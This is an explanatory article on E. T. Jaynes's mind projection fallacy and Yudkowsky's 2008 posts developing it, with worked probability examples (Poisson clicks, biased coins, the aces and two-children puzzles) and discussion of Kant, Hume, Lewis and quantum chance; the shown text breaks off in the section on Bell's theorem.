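# Yudkowsky's 2008 posts on the mind projection fallacy

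## What did E. T. Jaynes mean by the mind projection fallacy?

The mind projection fallacy is the mistake of treating something that belongs to one's own mind, such as a reaction, a concept or a state of ignorance, as a property of the thing one is thinking about. For example, people speak as if sweetness were in the sugar, but the entry *Mind projection fallacy* on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, points out that sugar has only its chemical properties, which the eater's brain interprets as sweet.

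The physicist Edwin Thompson Jaynes (1922–1998) named the mind projection fallacy in the late 1980s. He took his doctorate at Princeton under Eugene Wigner and taught at Washington University in St. Louis from 1960 until he retired in 1992. Statistical mechanics derives the behaviour of bulk matter from that of its particles. According to the Physics Today obituary *Edwin Thompson Jaynes* (2000), he began in 1957 to recast it as inference from partial information rather than a physical theory. *Physical Review* published this work against its referee's advice, and physicists were still arguing about it after his death.

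Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), took up Jaynes's term in three posts in 2008. They first appeared on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that he and Robin Hanson mainly wrote, and later moved to LessWrong, the community blog Yudkowsky founded in early 2009. LessWrong readers later reran the series with notices that date "Mind Projection Fallacy" to 11 March 2008 and "Probability is in the Mind" to the following day. The third post, "Chaotic Inversion", came out on 29 November. People sometimes date it to March too, probably because it comes soon after the other two in *Rationality* (2015), MIRI's ebook of around 340 of Yudkowsky's posts from 2006 to 2009. The contents list in the LessWrong Wiki's *Reductionism 101* numbers the three posts 192, 193 and 197.

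Yudkowsky discusses the subject in terms of map and territory. The map is a person's beliefs about the world, and the territory is the world itself. A later LessWrong entry, *Mind projection*, compares the fallacy to thinking that one could fold up the territory and put it in a pocket.

Jaynes cared most about one part of the map, probability, which frequentists and Bayesians interpret differently. Frequentists define a probability as the long-run frequency of an outcome in repeated trials, while Bayesians treat it as a reasoner's degree of uncertainty, which the reasoner should revise in light of new evidence using Bayes's theorem. Suppose someone tosses a coin and covers it with a hand. The coin already lies heads or tails. A frequentist who gives heads a probability of one half is describing how often heads would turn up over a long series of tosses. A Bayesian is describing the uncertainty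 of a person who has not looked. *Probability is in the Mind* calls this a state of partial information, meaning what a reasoner knows and does not know. If a second person peeks, that person's probability for heads becomes 1 or 0, though the coin has not changed.

The physicist Baierlein (2004), in a review of Jaynes's posthumous book *Probability Theory*, placed Jaynes in an "objective degree-of-belief" school, which holds that a probability must follow from the stated information by objective methods. On this view, a probability depends on a person's information rather than their taste, so two people with the same information should arrive at the same probability.

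### The Cambridge talk of 1988

Jaynes presented the fallacy in the opening talk of a 1988 workshop at St John's College, Cambridge, published as *Clearing Up Mysteries* (1989). He distinguished what philosophers call ontological statements, which describe the real world, from epistemological ones, which describe only a person's knowledge of it. Physicists aim to make the first kind when they predict what a system will do, and they make the second when they infer something from incomplete evidence. A frequency is ontological because anyone can measure it, whereas a probability is epistemological because a person assigns it to represent what he or she knows.

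Someone who forgets this distinction will read the equations of inference as a description of nature. Jaynes compared this mistake to a film projector, which makes marks on a tiny strip of film look like real objects moving across a large screen. He thought that everyone is under an "ego-driven temptation" to project private thoughts onto the world in the same way. He gave no psychological evidence for this claim, and Yudkowsky later suspected a different cause in "Chaotic Inversion".

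Jaynes wanted to use the distinction in physics, and his first example was sugar dissolved in water. Sugar spreads from where it is more concentrated to where it is less concentrated. But in a dilute solution, each sugar molecule meets almost nothing but water molecules, which knock it left as often as right. A physicist who averages over its possible motions therefore gets a drift of zero, which is plainly wrong.

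Jaynes argued that the physicist has left out something already known. There were more molecules on the crowded side a moment ago, so a molecule now at a given spot more probably came from that side. Including this prior knowledge through Bayes's theorem gives a net flow away from the crowded side, along with the formula for the speed of diffusion that Einstein had derived less directly. The forces on the molecule are the same in both calculations, and only the information differs. Jaynes remarked that people who think of probabilities as physically real feel it is wrong to change one merely because their knowledge has changed, so they keep getting zero.

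Jaynes also concluded from this that a failed prediction can be good news. A Bayesian calculation gives the best guess that the available information allows, but an unknown factor may still make it wrong. The failure is how scientists find out that the factor exists. Jaynes compared rejecting the method for such a failure to disconnecting a fire alarm because it rings.

### Two forms of the error

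Jaynes returned to the subject in *Probability Theory as Logic*, a talk given in 1989 and published in 1990, where he described how he had come to recognise the fallacy. Certain arguments in physics and statistics had bothered him since his student days, but he could not say why. In late 1987 he realised that the arguments that had troubled him for 40 years all contained the same mistake. He blamed the delay on the lack of a name for it, because he thought people reason clearly only where they have settled terms for their concepts.

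He then separated two forms of the mistake, which the Cambridge talk had run together in a single sentence:

- (A) My own imagination becomes a real property of Nature.
- (B) My own ignorance becomes an indeterminacy in Nature.

Jaynes's main example of form (A) is belief in gods. He supposed that people who knew nothing of physical law, but were well aware of their own will, asked who was causing a storm and concluded that it was a being like themselves with power over the weather. He cited no historian or anthropologist for this, and it is best read as an illustration. For Jaynes, the fallacy lies in asserting what one has only imagined, so he exempted science. Darwin and Wegener, who originated the theory of continental drift, also imagined things, and Jaynes counted them among his heroes for it. Unlike a believer in weather gods, a scientist treats what they imagine as a working hypothesis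 and is ready to drop it if observation contradicts it.

In form (B), a person admits to not knowing the cause of something and concludes that it has none. Jaynes made this charge mainly against the standard interpretation of quantum theory, where it remains in dispute, but he found the same habit throughout statistics. Statisticians speak of a "random variable" or a "stationary" series as if being random or stationary were a property like mass or length, and some of them devise tests for it. Jaynes replied that no experiment can show that a cause is absent, only that nobody has found one. He noted that one could write a hundred different computer programs in which a fixed rule determines every event from earlier ones, and their output would still look random to anyone who did not know the rule. This is a good argument against inferring randomness from data, but it does not establish that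 a hidden rule exists in any given case. A person who asserted one without testing for it would be committing form (A).

### The Poisson example

The 1990 paper also contains Jaynes's clearest demonstration of what goes wrong in a calculation when people take probabilities for physical influences. Imagine a detector that clicks at irregular moments but at a steady average rate, λ clicks an hour. For someone who knows the rate, the probability of n clicks in t hours follows the Poisson distribution:

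P(n) = e^(−λt) (λt)^n / n!

Its average is λt. At 5 clicks an hour, a person who knows only the rate expects 5 clicks in the first hour, give or take a little over 2. The first hour's count doesn't help that person predict the second hour's, because the rate already contains all the relevant information.

Now suppose the person learns that the detector clicked 10 times over two hours, and wants to estimate how many of those clicks fell in the first hour. To find the probability of an even split, divide the probability of 5 clicks in each hour by the probability of 10 clicks in all:

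P(5, then 5) = e^(−2λ) λ^10 / (5! × 5!)

P(10 in two hours) = e^(−2λ) (2λ)^10 / 10!

Both lines contain e^(−2λ) and λ^10, so the rate cancels, and what remains is 10! / (5! × 5! × 2^10), or 252/1024, about one quarter. The same cancellation happens for every other split. In general, if n₂ clicks occurred over a time t₂, the probability that n₁ of them fell in the first t₁ is

P(n₁ given n₂) = [n₂! / (n₁! (n₂ − n₁)!)] × (t₁/t₂)^n₁ × (1 − t₁/t₂)^(n₂ − n₁)

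and λ appears nowhere in it. This is the binomial distribution, and with two equal hours it matches the number of heads in 10 tosses of a fair coin. The expected count for the first hour is 5 whatever the rate. Even a person who knew the rate to be 20 an hour, and who would have guessed 20 before hearing the total, should now say 5. The reason is simple enough once one sees it. A higher rate makes clicks more frequent in both hours alike, so it bears on how many there will be, which the observer now knows, and has no bearing on how they divide. Jaynes showed that the answer is also the same for someone who never knew the rate, as long as it stayed constant.

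Knowing the total number of clicks makes the rate irrelevant to inferences about the first hour. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a probability measures a physical influence. On that idea, the rate should matter because it is the only cause at work in the first hour. Learning the total should make no difference, because the clicks it adds from the second hour cannot affect the first. Jaynes concluded that physical dependence and logical dependence are very different things. He also used everyday examples. Someone who hears raindrops on the window infers clouds overhead, though the sound of rain does not produce clouds.

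Using the total instead of the rate does make the estimate more accurate. Jaynes predicted, by what he called a hand-waving argument, that it would multiply the average squared error by 1 − t₁/t₂, and this factor is exact when the rate is known. At 5 clicks an hour, with a total over two hours, the average squared error for the first hour falls from 5 to 2.5.

The example refutes the view that every conditional probability (the probability of one thing given another) measures the strength of a cause. It is a weaker objection to frequentism. A frequentist could run the detector for thousands of two-hour stretches, keep the ones with exactly 10 clicks, and count how many had 5 in the first hour. The answer would be about a quarter, and finding it would not involve anyone's state of knowledge. Jaynes expected his opponents to make this reply. He answered that in nearly all real problems people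 want to know about the one case in front of them, and that a theory which covers only the long run doesn't answer their question.

### How far Jaynes took it

In the 1990 paper, Jaynes called the fallacy "ubiquitous in every area where people try to think", and his examples range from the gods of Egypt and Greece to the statistics of medical trials.

One of them concerns the mathematician Mark Kac, who had found that a famous equation in the theory of gases holds only if the particles' probabilities are independent of one another at the start. Kac wondered why nature should prepare such a strange distribution. Jaynes told him, "Nature does not prepare distributions, factorized or otherwise; she prepares states," and Kac thought he was joking. In Jaynes's view, the particles have definite positions and speeds, and the distribution describes a physicist's incomplete knowledge of them.

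The medical case is more contentious. Two researchers test the same treatment in different hospitals. One plans to stop at 100 patients, while the other plans to continue until the cure rate is definitely above 60 per cent. Both stop at 100 patients with 70 cures. Orthodox statisticians can draw different conclusions from the same results, because their methods take account of results that each plan could have produced but did not. Jaynes thought it absurd that an experimenter's private intentions should affect what anyone concludes about a treatment. Bayesians and their opponents had by then been arguing over this for 30 years, and an opponent could answer that a stopping plan is part of how the data came about, so it is a fact about the experiment as well as about the researcher's mind.

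Jaynes wrote that there can be no statistical test for randomness, just as there is no test for ugliness, because both exist only in the eye of the observer. The comparison with ugliness is already close to the best-known illustration in Yudkowsky's posts, a magazine cover on which an alien monster carries off a woman in a torn dress.

Later writers have tended to describe Jaynes's idea too narrowly. The philosopher Charles Taliaferro, in *Mind Projection* (2018), an entry in a handbook of bad arguments, traces the term to the Cambridge paper and presents it as part of a critique of probability in quantum theory. Yudkowsky credited Jaynes in *Mind Projection Fallacy* and fairly described him as most concerned with the mistreatment of probabilities. He added that the fallacy "generalizes as an error", and a reader could easily think the generalisation was Yudkowsky's own. But Jaynes had published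 it, along with the name and the two forms of the fallacy, 18 years before Yudkowsky's post.

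## How did Yudkowsky turn it into a general test for confused thinking?

Yudkowsky added a guess about how the error happens in the brain to Jaynes's idea, and over several posts he worked out a way for people to catch the error in their own judgements.

### The magazine cover

Yudkowsky begins *Mind Projection Fallacy* with the covers of old science-fiction magazines, which often showed an alien monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. He notes that the monsters never go after men in torn shirts. He thinks it very unlikely that a non-humanoid creature with a different evolutionary history would desire a human woman.

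Yudkowsky doubts that the artist made this mistake by reasoning that all minds work in much the same way, so a bug-eyed monster would share human tastes. He thinks the artist probably never considered the alien's mind. The artist was focused on the woman, and a torn dress makes her look sexier whether or not there is an alien in the picture.

Yudkowsky explains this with an analogy from programming, where a program may keep a record of each object's features. He suggests that the brain has something like a record for the woman, with an entry Woman.sexiness alongside Woman.height and Woman.weight. The record has no entry for who is judging her, so her attractiveness feels like a fact about her, just as her height does, and it seems to follow that the alien will be attracted too.

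This mechanism is a conjecture. Yudkowsky introduces it with the word "apparently", allows that the brain may only do something "metaphorically similar", and offers no experiment. The fact that English grammar treats "she is attractive" just like "she is tall" doesn't show how the brain stores either judgement.

One reader of the post also noticed that the magazine cover combines two errors that can occur separately. The first is to treat attractiveness as a property of the woman herself, and the second is to assume that an alien could respond to it. A person might know that attractiveness depends on the observer and still assume that aliens have human tastes. Another might be right that some property belongs to the woman but wrong to think that an alien could perceive it.

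Other readers objected to the example itself. They argued that the artist drew the cover to attract human buyers, so what matters is whom the buyers find attractive. The alien might want the woman for food, and her dress might have torn in the struggle. This is a good objection to using the covers as evidence, because it explains the torn dresses and the missing men at least as well as Yudkowsky does and leaves no reason to think that the artists were confused. It doesn't undermine the point that attractiveness depends on who is looking, and it doesn't apply to stories such as *King Kong*, where the monster plainly wants the woman in particular.

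Another reader gave a better example from real life. A theology professor used to ask whether babies had evolved to be cute. The professor treated cuteness as a feature of babies, and so didn't consider that adults might have evolved to find babies cute. Someone replied that both may have happened.

### Sound, Kant and Hume

Yudkowsky extends the fallacy to three further cases, which he lists in a single sentence without arguing for them. The best is the quarrel over whether a tree that falls in a deserted forest makes a sound, which he had discussed in earlier posts summarized on LessWrong's page *2008 Articles/Summaries*. Albert says that it does, meaning that there are acoustic vibrations, and Barry says that it doesn't, meaning that nobody has an auditory experience. Before the quarrel, either man would have happily settled the definition with a coin flip. Once they are arguing, each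 feels that the word has a correct meaning and that the other has it wrong.

Albert and Barry are projecting the link between a word and a concept. That link exists in the heads of people who use the word, but it feels like a property of the word itself. Yudkowsky suggests that evolution favoured this shortcut, because a person who hears "Tiger!" and stops to think about what those syllables mean to others in the tribe will be eaten. His remedy is to forbid the word "sound". Albert must then say that the tree generates vibrations and Barry that it generates no experiences, and they find that they agree. Most philosophical disputes are harder to settle, but this example shows that the diagnosis can help resolve one.

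Immanuel Kant is a much stranger example of the fallacy. Yudkowsky cites his "declaration that space by its very nature is flat", meaning that it obeys Euclid's geometry. Kant did regard that geometry as certain, but he argued in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) that space is the form in which the human senses present things. He denied that it is an "intrinsic property" of the things themselves, the same phrase Yudkowsky uses for the artist's view of the woman. Kant wrote that we can speak of space "solely from the human standpoint", and that we cannot judge whether other thinking beings are under the same conditions. In his view, everyone else mistook a feature of the mind for a feature of the world. When LessWrong reran the post in 2012, Tyrrell McAllister commented that Kant had, if anything, committed the opposite error.

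One could defend Yudkowsky by pointing out that Kant was cautious only about things in themselves. He held that every object we can experience must fit the geometry we find in our own minds, and that we know this for certain before we look. But general relativity describes the space around a massive body as curved, and measurements of light passing near the Sun agree with it. So Kant did mistake a limit on what he could picture for a law that all observations must obey. His error is related to the artist's, but the artist supposedly forgot the mind's contribution altogether, while Kant's argument is almost entirely about that contribution.

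The charge against Hume starts from a misdescription. Yudkowsky says Hume defined "a priori ideas" as those discoverable by thought alone, "without dependence on what is anywhere existent in the universe". Hume used that phrase in the *Enquiry* (1748), in the section *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, to describe propositions that state relations between ideas, such as that three times five is half of thirty. He was not describing ideas themselves, all of which he thought came from experience.

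Yudkowsky had explained his complaint in an earlier post, *A Priori*, where he took the line from Wikipedia and correctly applied it to relations of ideas. He argued that thoughts are themselves "existent in the universe" because they are the operation of physical brains. Someone who adds one and one in their head depends on an event in their neurons, even though it feels like consulting nothing. He also asked why a thirsty hunter-gatherer can't use the brain's supposed "a priori truth factory" to find water.

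Hume's literal wording does invite that complaint, but his point was about what makes a theorem true. He wrote that Euclid's theorems would stay true even if there had never been a circle or triangle in nature, which is compatible with every thought being a physical event. The thirsty hunter-gatherer doesn't count against Hume either. In the same section, he argued that we can't learn matters of fact by thought alone. One of his examples was that Adam, however well he reasoned, could not have inferred from water's fluidity and transparency that it would suffocate him.

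Hume had described the fallacy some 250 years before Jaynes named it. In the section of the *Treatise* (1739) titled *Of the idea of necessary connexion*, he asked where people get the idea that a cause must produce its effect. Someone who watches one billiard ball strike another sees only the balls touch and one movement follow the other. After many repetitions, they see the first movement and expect the second out of habit. Hume thought this feeling of expectation gives people the idea of necessity, which they then take to be something in the balls. He wrote that the mind has "a great propensity to spread itself on external objects".

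He expected readers to find this extravagant, and many philosophers still reject it. Yudkowsky's version has the same difficulty. Minds project some things onto the world, but showing that any particular thing is projected takes a separate argument.

### Chaotic Inversion

All these cases are about other people's mistakes, but in *Chaotic Inversion*, published that November, Yudkowsky describes catching one of his own. He could make himself face a hard problem when he first saw it and stay with it for years, but he had always struggled to work steadily from hour to hour. Some friends asked what he did when he couldn't work, and he said that he browsed random websites or watched a short video. They suggested a film instead. He began to explain that he needed short activities because he might become able to work again at any time and couldn't predict when, and then he stopped.

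His friends seemed to assume that people could predict this. He had always treated his working hours as chaotic, though he had never put it in those words. It occurred to him that they might be no more chaotic than anyone else's, and he might just be unusually bad at predicting them. Jaynes had described the same error in quantum theory, where people mistook their own ignorance for an indeterminacy in nature.

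Yudkowsky's evidence was thin, and he put the idea forward only as a possibility. Other people can predict their working hours, but that doesn't show that his were predictable. He could have recorded his sleep, meals and working hours for a few months to see whether any pattern emerged, but he doesn't mention doing so. He also admitted that the new diagnosis fixed nothing right away, since "Saying 'I'm ignorant' doesn't make you knowledgeable." But it did change where to look next, because a person who thinks their working hours are chaotic has no reason to study them.

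Yudkowsky also implicitly disagreed with Jaynes's view that an ego-driven temptation causes the fallacy. He suspected that people overlook the explanation "I'm stupid" because they notice only a chaotic feature of their surroundings and aren't thinking of themselves at all, not because they think so highly of themselves. The artist in his earlier post similarly draws the woman without considering who is judging her. Yudkowsky did not test his explanation either, but the anecdote fits it better than it fits Jaynes's, since Yudkowsky accepted the unflattering answer as soon as he thought of it. His explanation also suggests an easier remedy than curing vanity, because people who have forgotten to consider themselves may only need a reminder.

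### The same move in other posts

Yudkowsky had already turned that reminder into a technique in *Righting a Wrong Question*, the post just before the magazine-cover one in the series. When a question seems impossible to answer, he advises asking why you believe what it assumes. "Why do I have free will?" becomes "Why do I think I have free will?" Even if there is no free will, the belief in it exists and has a cause.

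Yudkowsky's example is his belief that he is wearing socks. He believes it because he sees them, and he sees them because they reflect light into his eyes. The chain of causes leads back to real socks, so the belief is sound. A traveller who sees a lake in the desert can trace the belief back in the same way, but the chain leads to a mirage. Yudkowsky rules out the explanation "I believe in free will because I have it". Each link must be something that is not itself confusing, and he asks where in the brain a free-will sensor would be and how it would work.

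A reader objected that the socks chain breaks this rule because it skips the step in which the brain recognises a pattern of light as socks, whatever their angle, colour or number of holes. In 2008 nobody could explain that step well enough to build a machine that did it reliably. Engineers have since built such machines, which weakens the objection, but the reader was right that a causal chain can exist long before anyone can explain it.

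The technique works less well on consciousness, which is on Yudkowsky's list of questions to rephrase. One reader who asked "Why do I think I'm conscious?" kept wanting to answer "Because I am." Others argued that a full account of why people believe they are conscious would still not explain why there is any experience. Philosophers have long disputed whether that is right, and rephrasing the question does not settle it.

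In *Qualitatively Confused*, Yudkowsky asks why people mix up belief and truth in the first place, as when someone says that different societies have different truths. He blames thinking in yes-or-no terms. For a person who is simply certain that snow is white, "I believe snow is white" and "it is true that snow is white" seem to come to the same thing. He recommends using numbers instead. Suppose the person gives "snow is white" a probability of 70 per cent. Yudkowsky scores the accuracy of such a belief by taking the logarithm, to base 2, of the probability given to whatever turns out to be the case:

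If snow is white: log₂(0.7) ≈ −0.51

If it is not: log₂(0.3) ≈ −1.74

A score closer to zero is better. Before finding out whether the snow is white, the person should expect an average score of 0.7 × (−0.51) + 0.3 × (−1.74), or about −0.88. They can be almost certain that their degree of belief is 70 per cent, so that belief about their own belief scores close to 0. The degree of belief, its accuracy and the person's certainty about holding it have different values, while the snow is white. Yudkowsky hoped that the different values would make these things harder to confuse, but he had no evidence that they do.

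In *Reductionism*, posted on 16 March 2008, Yudkowsky extended the idea to science. He recalls a man who said he had been a Navy gunner and insisted that relativity gives the wrong answer for artillery shells, because Newton's mechanics governs objects at that speed. Yudkowsky told him that relativity is always more accurate, and that gunners use Newton's mechanics because it is quicker to calculate. For a shell travelling at a kilometre a second, the relativistic correction is only about six parts in a trillion. The man had mistaken a convenient choice of method for a difference in how nature works.

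Yudkowsky also applies the mind projection fallacy to levels of description. An engineer's model of a Boeing 747 represents wings and airflow but no quarks, although the aircraft consists of quarks. A complete model of the particles would not include wings explicitly, but with close enough study anyone could work out where they were. So people use several levels to describe an aircraft that itself has only one. *Reductionism* therefore presents reductionism as disbelief in a form of the mind projection fallacy.

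A reader asked whether, on this view, the mind of a cognitive scientist exists only in the mind of a cognitive scientist. LessWrong's wiki entry on reductionism suggests an answer, which is that higher-level concepts can refer to real clusters among the arrangements of matter. A wing or a mind can then be a real pattern in the particles without being an extra cause. Philosophers who think that higher levels have causes of their own would object that they reached their view by argument, and that calling it a projection assumes they are wrong.

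### The test as a procedure

Yudkowsky never wrote the method out as a set of instructions, but these posts together imply one:

1. State the judgement as a claim about the thing: the woman is attractive, or my working hours are chaotic.
2. Add the person who is judging. Ask whether someone with a different body, history or stock of information might judge differently while the thing stayed the same.
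3. Trace how the judgement came about, without using the disputed property as one of the steps.
4. If the trail leads to a feature of the thing, keep the claim. If it ends in the person, restate it: I find her attractive, or I can't predict when I will be able to work.
5. Look for evidence about the restated claim, which may also be false.

The second step can mislead whether observers agree or differ. An alien without eyes could not see the woman's height, but she would still have a height, and the alien could measure it by touch. People are also so alike that they can easily mistake a shared reaction for a fact about the object, which is presumably why Yudkowsky's best-known example uses an alien.

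People have found the test hard to apply. A LessWrong reader who started the thread *Examples of the Mind Projection Fallacy?* reported that a group discussing the fallacy could name essentially two examples, probability and taste, where people confuse "I like this" with "this is good". If beliefs feel like direct perception, as Yudkowsky says, people should find their own projections hard to spot. But they would also struggle for examples if the fallacy were less common than Jaynes supposed, and one group's difficulty isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

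The Sally-Anne test, a well-known psychology experiment, came up in the replies. A child watches a puppet see a sweet go under one box. The puppet leaves, someone moves the sweet to another box, and the experimenter asks where the puppet will look for it. Very young children tend to name the new box, as if everyone knew what they know. One parent in the thread tried it on a three-year-old, who confidently gave the wrong answer. The test is better evidence than a magazine cover, but it shows children misjudging what someone else knows, which is only part of what Yudkowsky had in mind.

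One contributor made the more contentious suggestion that the labour theory of value, which ties a product's value to the work needed to make it, is a mind projection fallacy because value exists only in minds. Another replied that this confused a product's usefulness with the labour socially necessary to produce it, which Marxists distinguish. They disagreed about what "value" means, much as Albert and Barry had disagreed about "sound".

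## Is probability only in the mind?

*Probability is in the Mind* consists mostly of puzzles about coins, cards and children. Yudkowsky uses them to defend Jaynes's claim that a probability describes a person's information, and to argue that the things themselves have no further "real probability". The puzzles support the first claim much better than the second.

### A coin known only to be biased

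In Yudkowsky's example, someone tosses a coin and covers it, knowing only that it is biased, not which way or by how much. His imaginary frequentist says the probability of heads can be anything except 0.5, because 0.5 would mean the coin had an inherent tendency to land heads as often as tails. His Bayesian says it is 0.5, because nothing the person knows favours either side.

Some numbers make the Bayesian's answer easier to follow. Suppose the coin lands heads either 80 per cent or 20 per cent of the time, and the person has no reason to think one more likely than the other. Then

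P(heads) = ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.5

The bias makes no difference to the first toss, but it matters for the second. If the first toss lands heads, Bayes's theorem raises the probability that the coin favours heads from 0.5 to 0.8, and so

P(second head, given a first) = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

For a coin the person knew to be fair, the answer would still be 0.5. So someone who gives both coins 0.5 on the first toss is not ignoring the bias.

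Yudkowsky's Bayesian also mentions theorems showing that people who mishandle partial knowledge will make stupid bets. The best known is the Dutch book theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* explains. Suppose a person thinks 40 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 on heads, and for another that pays $1 on tails. They will sell both for 80 cents and have to pay out $1 however the coin lands. The theorem shows that the two probabilities should add up to 1, but not that each should be a half. Pricing the tickets at 90 cents and 10 cents avoids the guaranteed loss just as well as pricing both at 50 cents.

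The coin's probability of 1/2 comes from the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when no evidence favours any of them. This works for the coin, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case where it fails. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to 1 foot. If all lengths are equally likely, the probability that the next cube's side is shorter than half a foot is 1/2. But such a cube has faces smaller than a quarter of a square foot, so if all areas are equally likely, the probability is 1/4. If all volumes are equally likely, it is 1/8. This is awkward for Jaynes, who thought a person's information should fix the probability.

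Yudkowsky's portrait of a frequentist is unfair because the character combines the frequency theory with the propensity theory of Charles Peirce and Karl Popper, which treats a probability as a physical tendency. Richard von Mises, a leading frequentist, thought that probability applied only to an endless series of trials, and that the "probability of death" of a single person had no meaning. He could have agreed that the coin's long-run frequency of heads was not 0.5, but he would have refused to give any probability to the one toss under the hand. Yudkowsky's objection that people have to plan for single cases is an even better one against von Mises than against the character.

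### Tosses that someone can predict

Yudkowsky next imagines a machine that tosses a coin and gets heads half the time. A robot with very sharp eyes and a good grasp of physics watches the machine prepare each toss and predicts the result with 90 per cent accuracy. An ordinary onlooker gives heads a probability of 0.5, while the robot gives it 0.9 or 0.1. Yudkowsky says that neither observer's probability is the real one, because they have different information.

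A frequentist can accept the numbers but reject the conclusion. Half of all the tosses land heads, and so do nine tenths of those the robot predicts will land heads. Both are facts about the tosses, regardless of who knows them. But when someone asks about the next toss, the frequentist still needs a reason to use one group rather than the other. The Bayesian's reason is that we should use everything we know.

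Real coins are slightly predictable too. In 2007 Persi Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery calculated that a coin tossed by hand wobbles, spends more of its flight with its starting side up, and should land on that side about 51 per cent of the time. Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues tested this in *Fair Coins Tend to Land on the Same Side They Started* (2025), with 48 people, 44 kinds of coin and 350,757 tosses. Each person tossed in runs of about 100, chose the first starting side at random, caught the coin in the hand, and began the next toss with the side that had just landed up. The coins landed on their starting side 178,079 times, or 50.8 per cent, and landed heads 50.0 per cent of the time.

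The share of tosses that landed on the starting side ranged from 48.7 to 60.1 per cent between people, and the effect faded with practice. The tossers knew the hypothesis, so some could have steered their results, though they filmed themselves and an audit of the videos found nothing suspicious. Without the four people with the highest rates, the overall share was still 50.6 per cent. According to the University of Amsterdam (2023), someone who knew the starting side and bet $1 on each of 1,000 tosses would come out about $19 ahead on average.

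A tossed coin is slightly more likely to land on the side that started facing up. This fits Yudkowsky's view that a probability depends on what the person assigning it knows. For the same toss, an observer who saw the starting side should give it slightly more than a half, and one who didn't should give heads exactly a half. But the observer who saw the starting side has learned something about the world. The coin's tendency to land on that side comes from the way it wobbles, and existed before anyone measured it.

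A reader of Yudkowsky's post raised a similar point about dice, asking whether a fair die really has a one in six chance of landing on each number. Another reader answered with a picture from Jaynes, a map of all the ways a coin could leave someone's fingers, with black for tosses that land heads and white for those that land tails. The two colours alternate so finely that the person can locate the toss only within a patch of grey, and the shade of grey is their probability of heads. This explains how a coin can obey exact laws and still be unpredictable. But the coin and the laws of motion determine the pattern of black and white, so the shade depends on more than the person's ignorance.

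### Aces and boys

Yudkowsky's card puzzle uses four cards: the ace and two of spades, and the ace and two of hearts. He draws two at random, which gives six equally likely hands.

| Hand | "At least one ace?" | "The ace of spades?" |
|---|---|---|
| Ace of spades, ace of hearts | Yes | Yes |
| Ace of spades, two of spades | Yes | Yes |
| Ace of spades, two of hearts | Yes | Yes |
| Ace of hearts, two of spades | Yes | No |
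| Ace of hearts, two of hearts | Yes | No |
| Two of spades, two of hearts | No | No |

If he says he has at least one ace, this removes only the pair of twos. One of the five remaining hands is a pair of aces, so the probability that he has both aces is 1/5. If he says he has the ace of spades, three hands remain, and the probability is 1/3. It would also be 1/3 if he said he had the ace of hearts. That seems paradoxical, because anyone with at least one ace must have one of those two.

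Yudkowsky says the puzzle seems paradoxical only if you think of the probability as a property of the cards. A simpler explanation is that someone who argues "it is 1/3 either way, so it must be 1/3" has counted the hand with both aces twice. Three hands contain the ace of spades and three contain the ace of hearts, but only five contain an ace, because one hand contains both. A frequentist who dealt thousands of hands would find the same fractions, so the puzzle doesn't favour either school.

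The puzzle about children works the same way. A mathematician has two children, and each is equally likely to be a boy or a girl. The possibilities, in order of birth, are boy-boy, boy-girl, girl-boy and girl-girl. If someone asks whether at least one is a boy and she says yes, her answer rules out only girl-girl, and the probability of two boys is 1/3. If she instead says that the eldest is a boy, this also rules out girl-boy, and the probability is 1/2.

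The answer also depends on how the information came to light. Suppose nobody asks, and she picks one of her children at random and mentions that child's sex, which is male. A mother of two boys would always mention a boy, but a mother of one boy and one girl would do so only half the time. The probability of two boys is therefore

(¼ × 1) / (¼ × 1 + ½ × ½) = 1/2

The listener again knows that she has at least one boy, but the probability is no longer 1/3. Yudkowsky avoids this trap by specifying the listener's question. Likewise, in the card example, if he turns over one of his two cards at random and it is an ace, the probability of a pair is 1/3, whichever ace it is.

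So a probability depends on what a person knows and how they came to know it. Someone who believes in objective chances can accept this, because the chance of drawing each hand could be a fact about the shuffle even if the listener's probability changed with every answer.

### Lewis and the case for chance

In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), the philosopher David Lewis called himself a subjectivist about probability but still thought that science needs objective chances. His example was a tritium atom, which has a certain chance of decaying within a year whatever anyone believes about it. He distinguished chance from credence, which is a person's degree of belief, and from frequency, since a fair coin can land heads on every toss.

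Lewis connected chance and credence with a series of questions. If someone is sure that a coin has a 50 per cent chance of heads, how strongly should they believe that it will land heads? Obviously 50 per cent. Suppose they then learn that it landed heads in 86 of the last 100 tosses but somehow remain sure about the chance. Their answer should still be 50 per cent, because past tosses matter only for what they reveal about the chance. A witness who saw how the coin landed is different, because that evidence bears directly on the result. Lewis called such evidence inadmissible and summed up the rest in his Principal Principle:

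C(A given X and E) = x

Here C is a reasonable person's initial credence, A is an outcome, X is the proposition that the chance of A is x, and E is any admissible evidence. A person who is unsure of the chance should average the possible chances, weighted by their credence in each. In Lewis's example, someone gives 27 per cent credence to a 50 per cent chance of heads, 22 per cent to a 35 per cent chance, and 51 per cent to an 80 per cent chance, so their credence in heads should be 62 per cent.

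The calculation for the biased coin had the same form, with 80 and 20 per cent as the possible chances. Yudkowsky's example therefore begins with what looks like an objective chance, since the coin has a bias that its owner can be wrong about. Jaynes could reply that the bias is a frequency, or a lopsided weight, and that neither is a probability. That reply works for coins, whose behaviour follows from mechanics. It is harder to apply to radioactive atoms, because their decay rates are just as stable and physicists know of no mechanism that determines when a particular atom will decay.

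### Quantum mechanics and Bell's theorem

Loewer (2004), in *David Lewis's Humean Theory of Objective Chance*, pointed out that quantum mechanics posits objective chances, although philosophers hardly agree on what they are. Loewer explained elsewhere that in the versions where a system's quantum state "collapses", the laws themselves specify several possible futures and a chance for each. If one of these versions is true, two atoms could be exactly alike and only one might decay today. A person who couldn't predict which one wouldn't be missing any information.

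Einstein hoped that a deeper theory would supply the missing information. The physicist John Bell showed in 1964 that one natural kind of theory cannot do so. Physicists can prepare pairs of particles that always give opposite results, one "up" and one "down", when two distant experimenters measure them along the same direction. These results make it seem likely that each particle had a set result for every direction from the start, and that nobody knew what it was.

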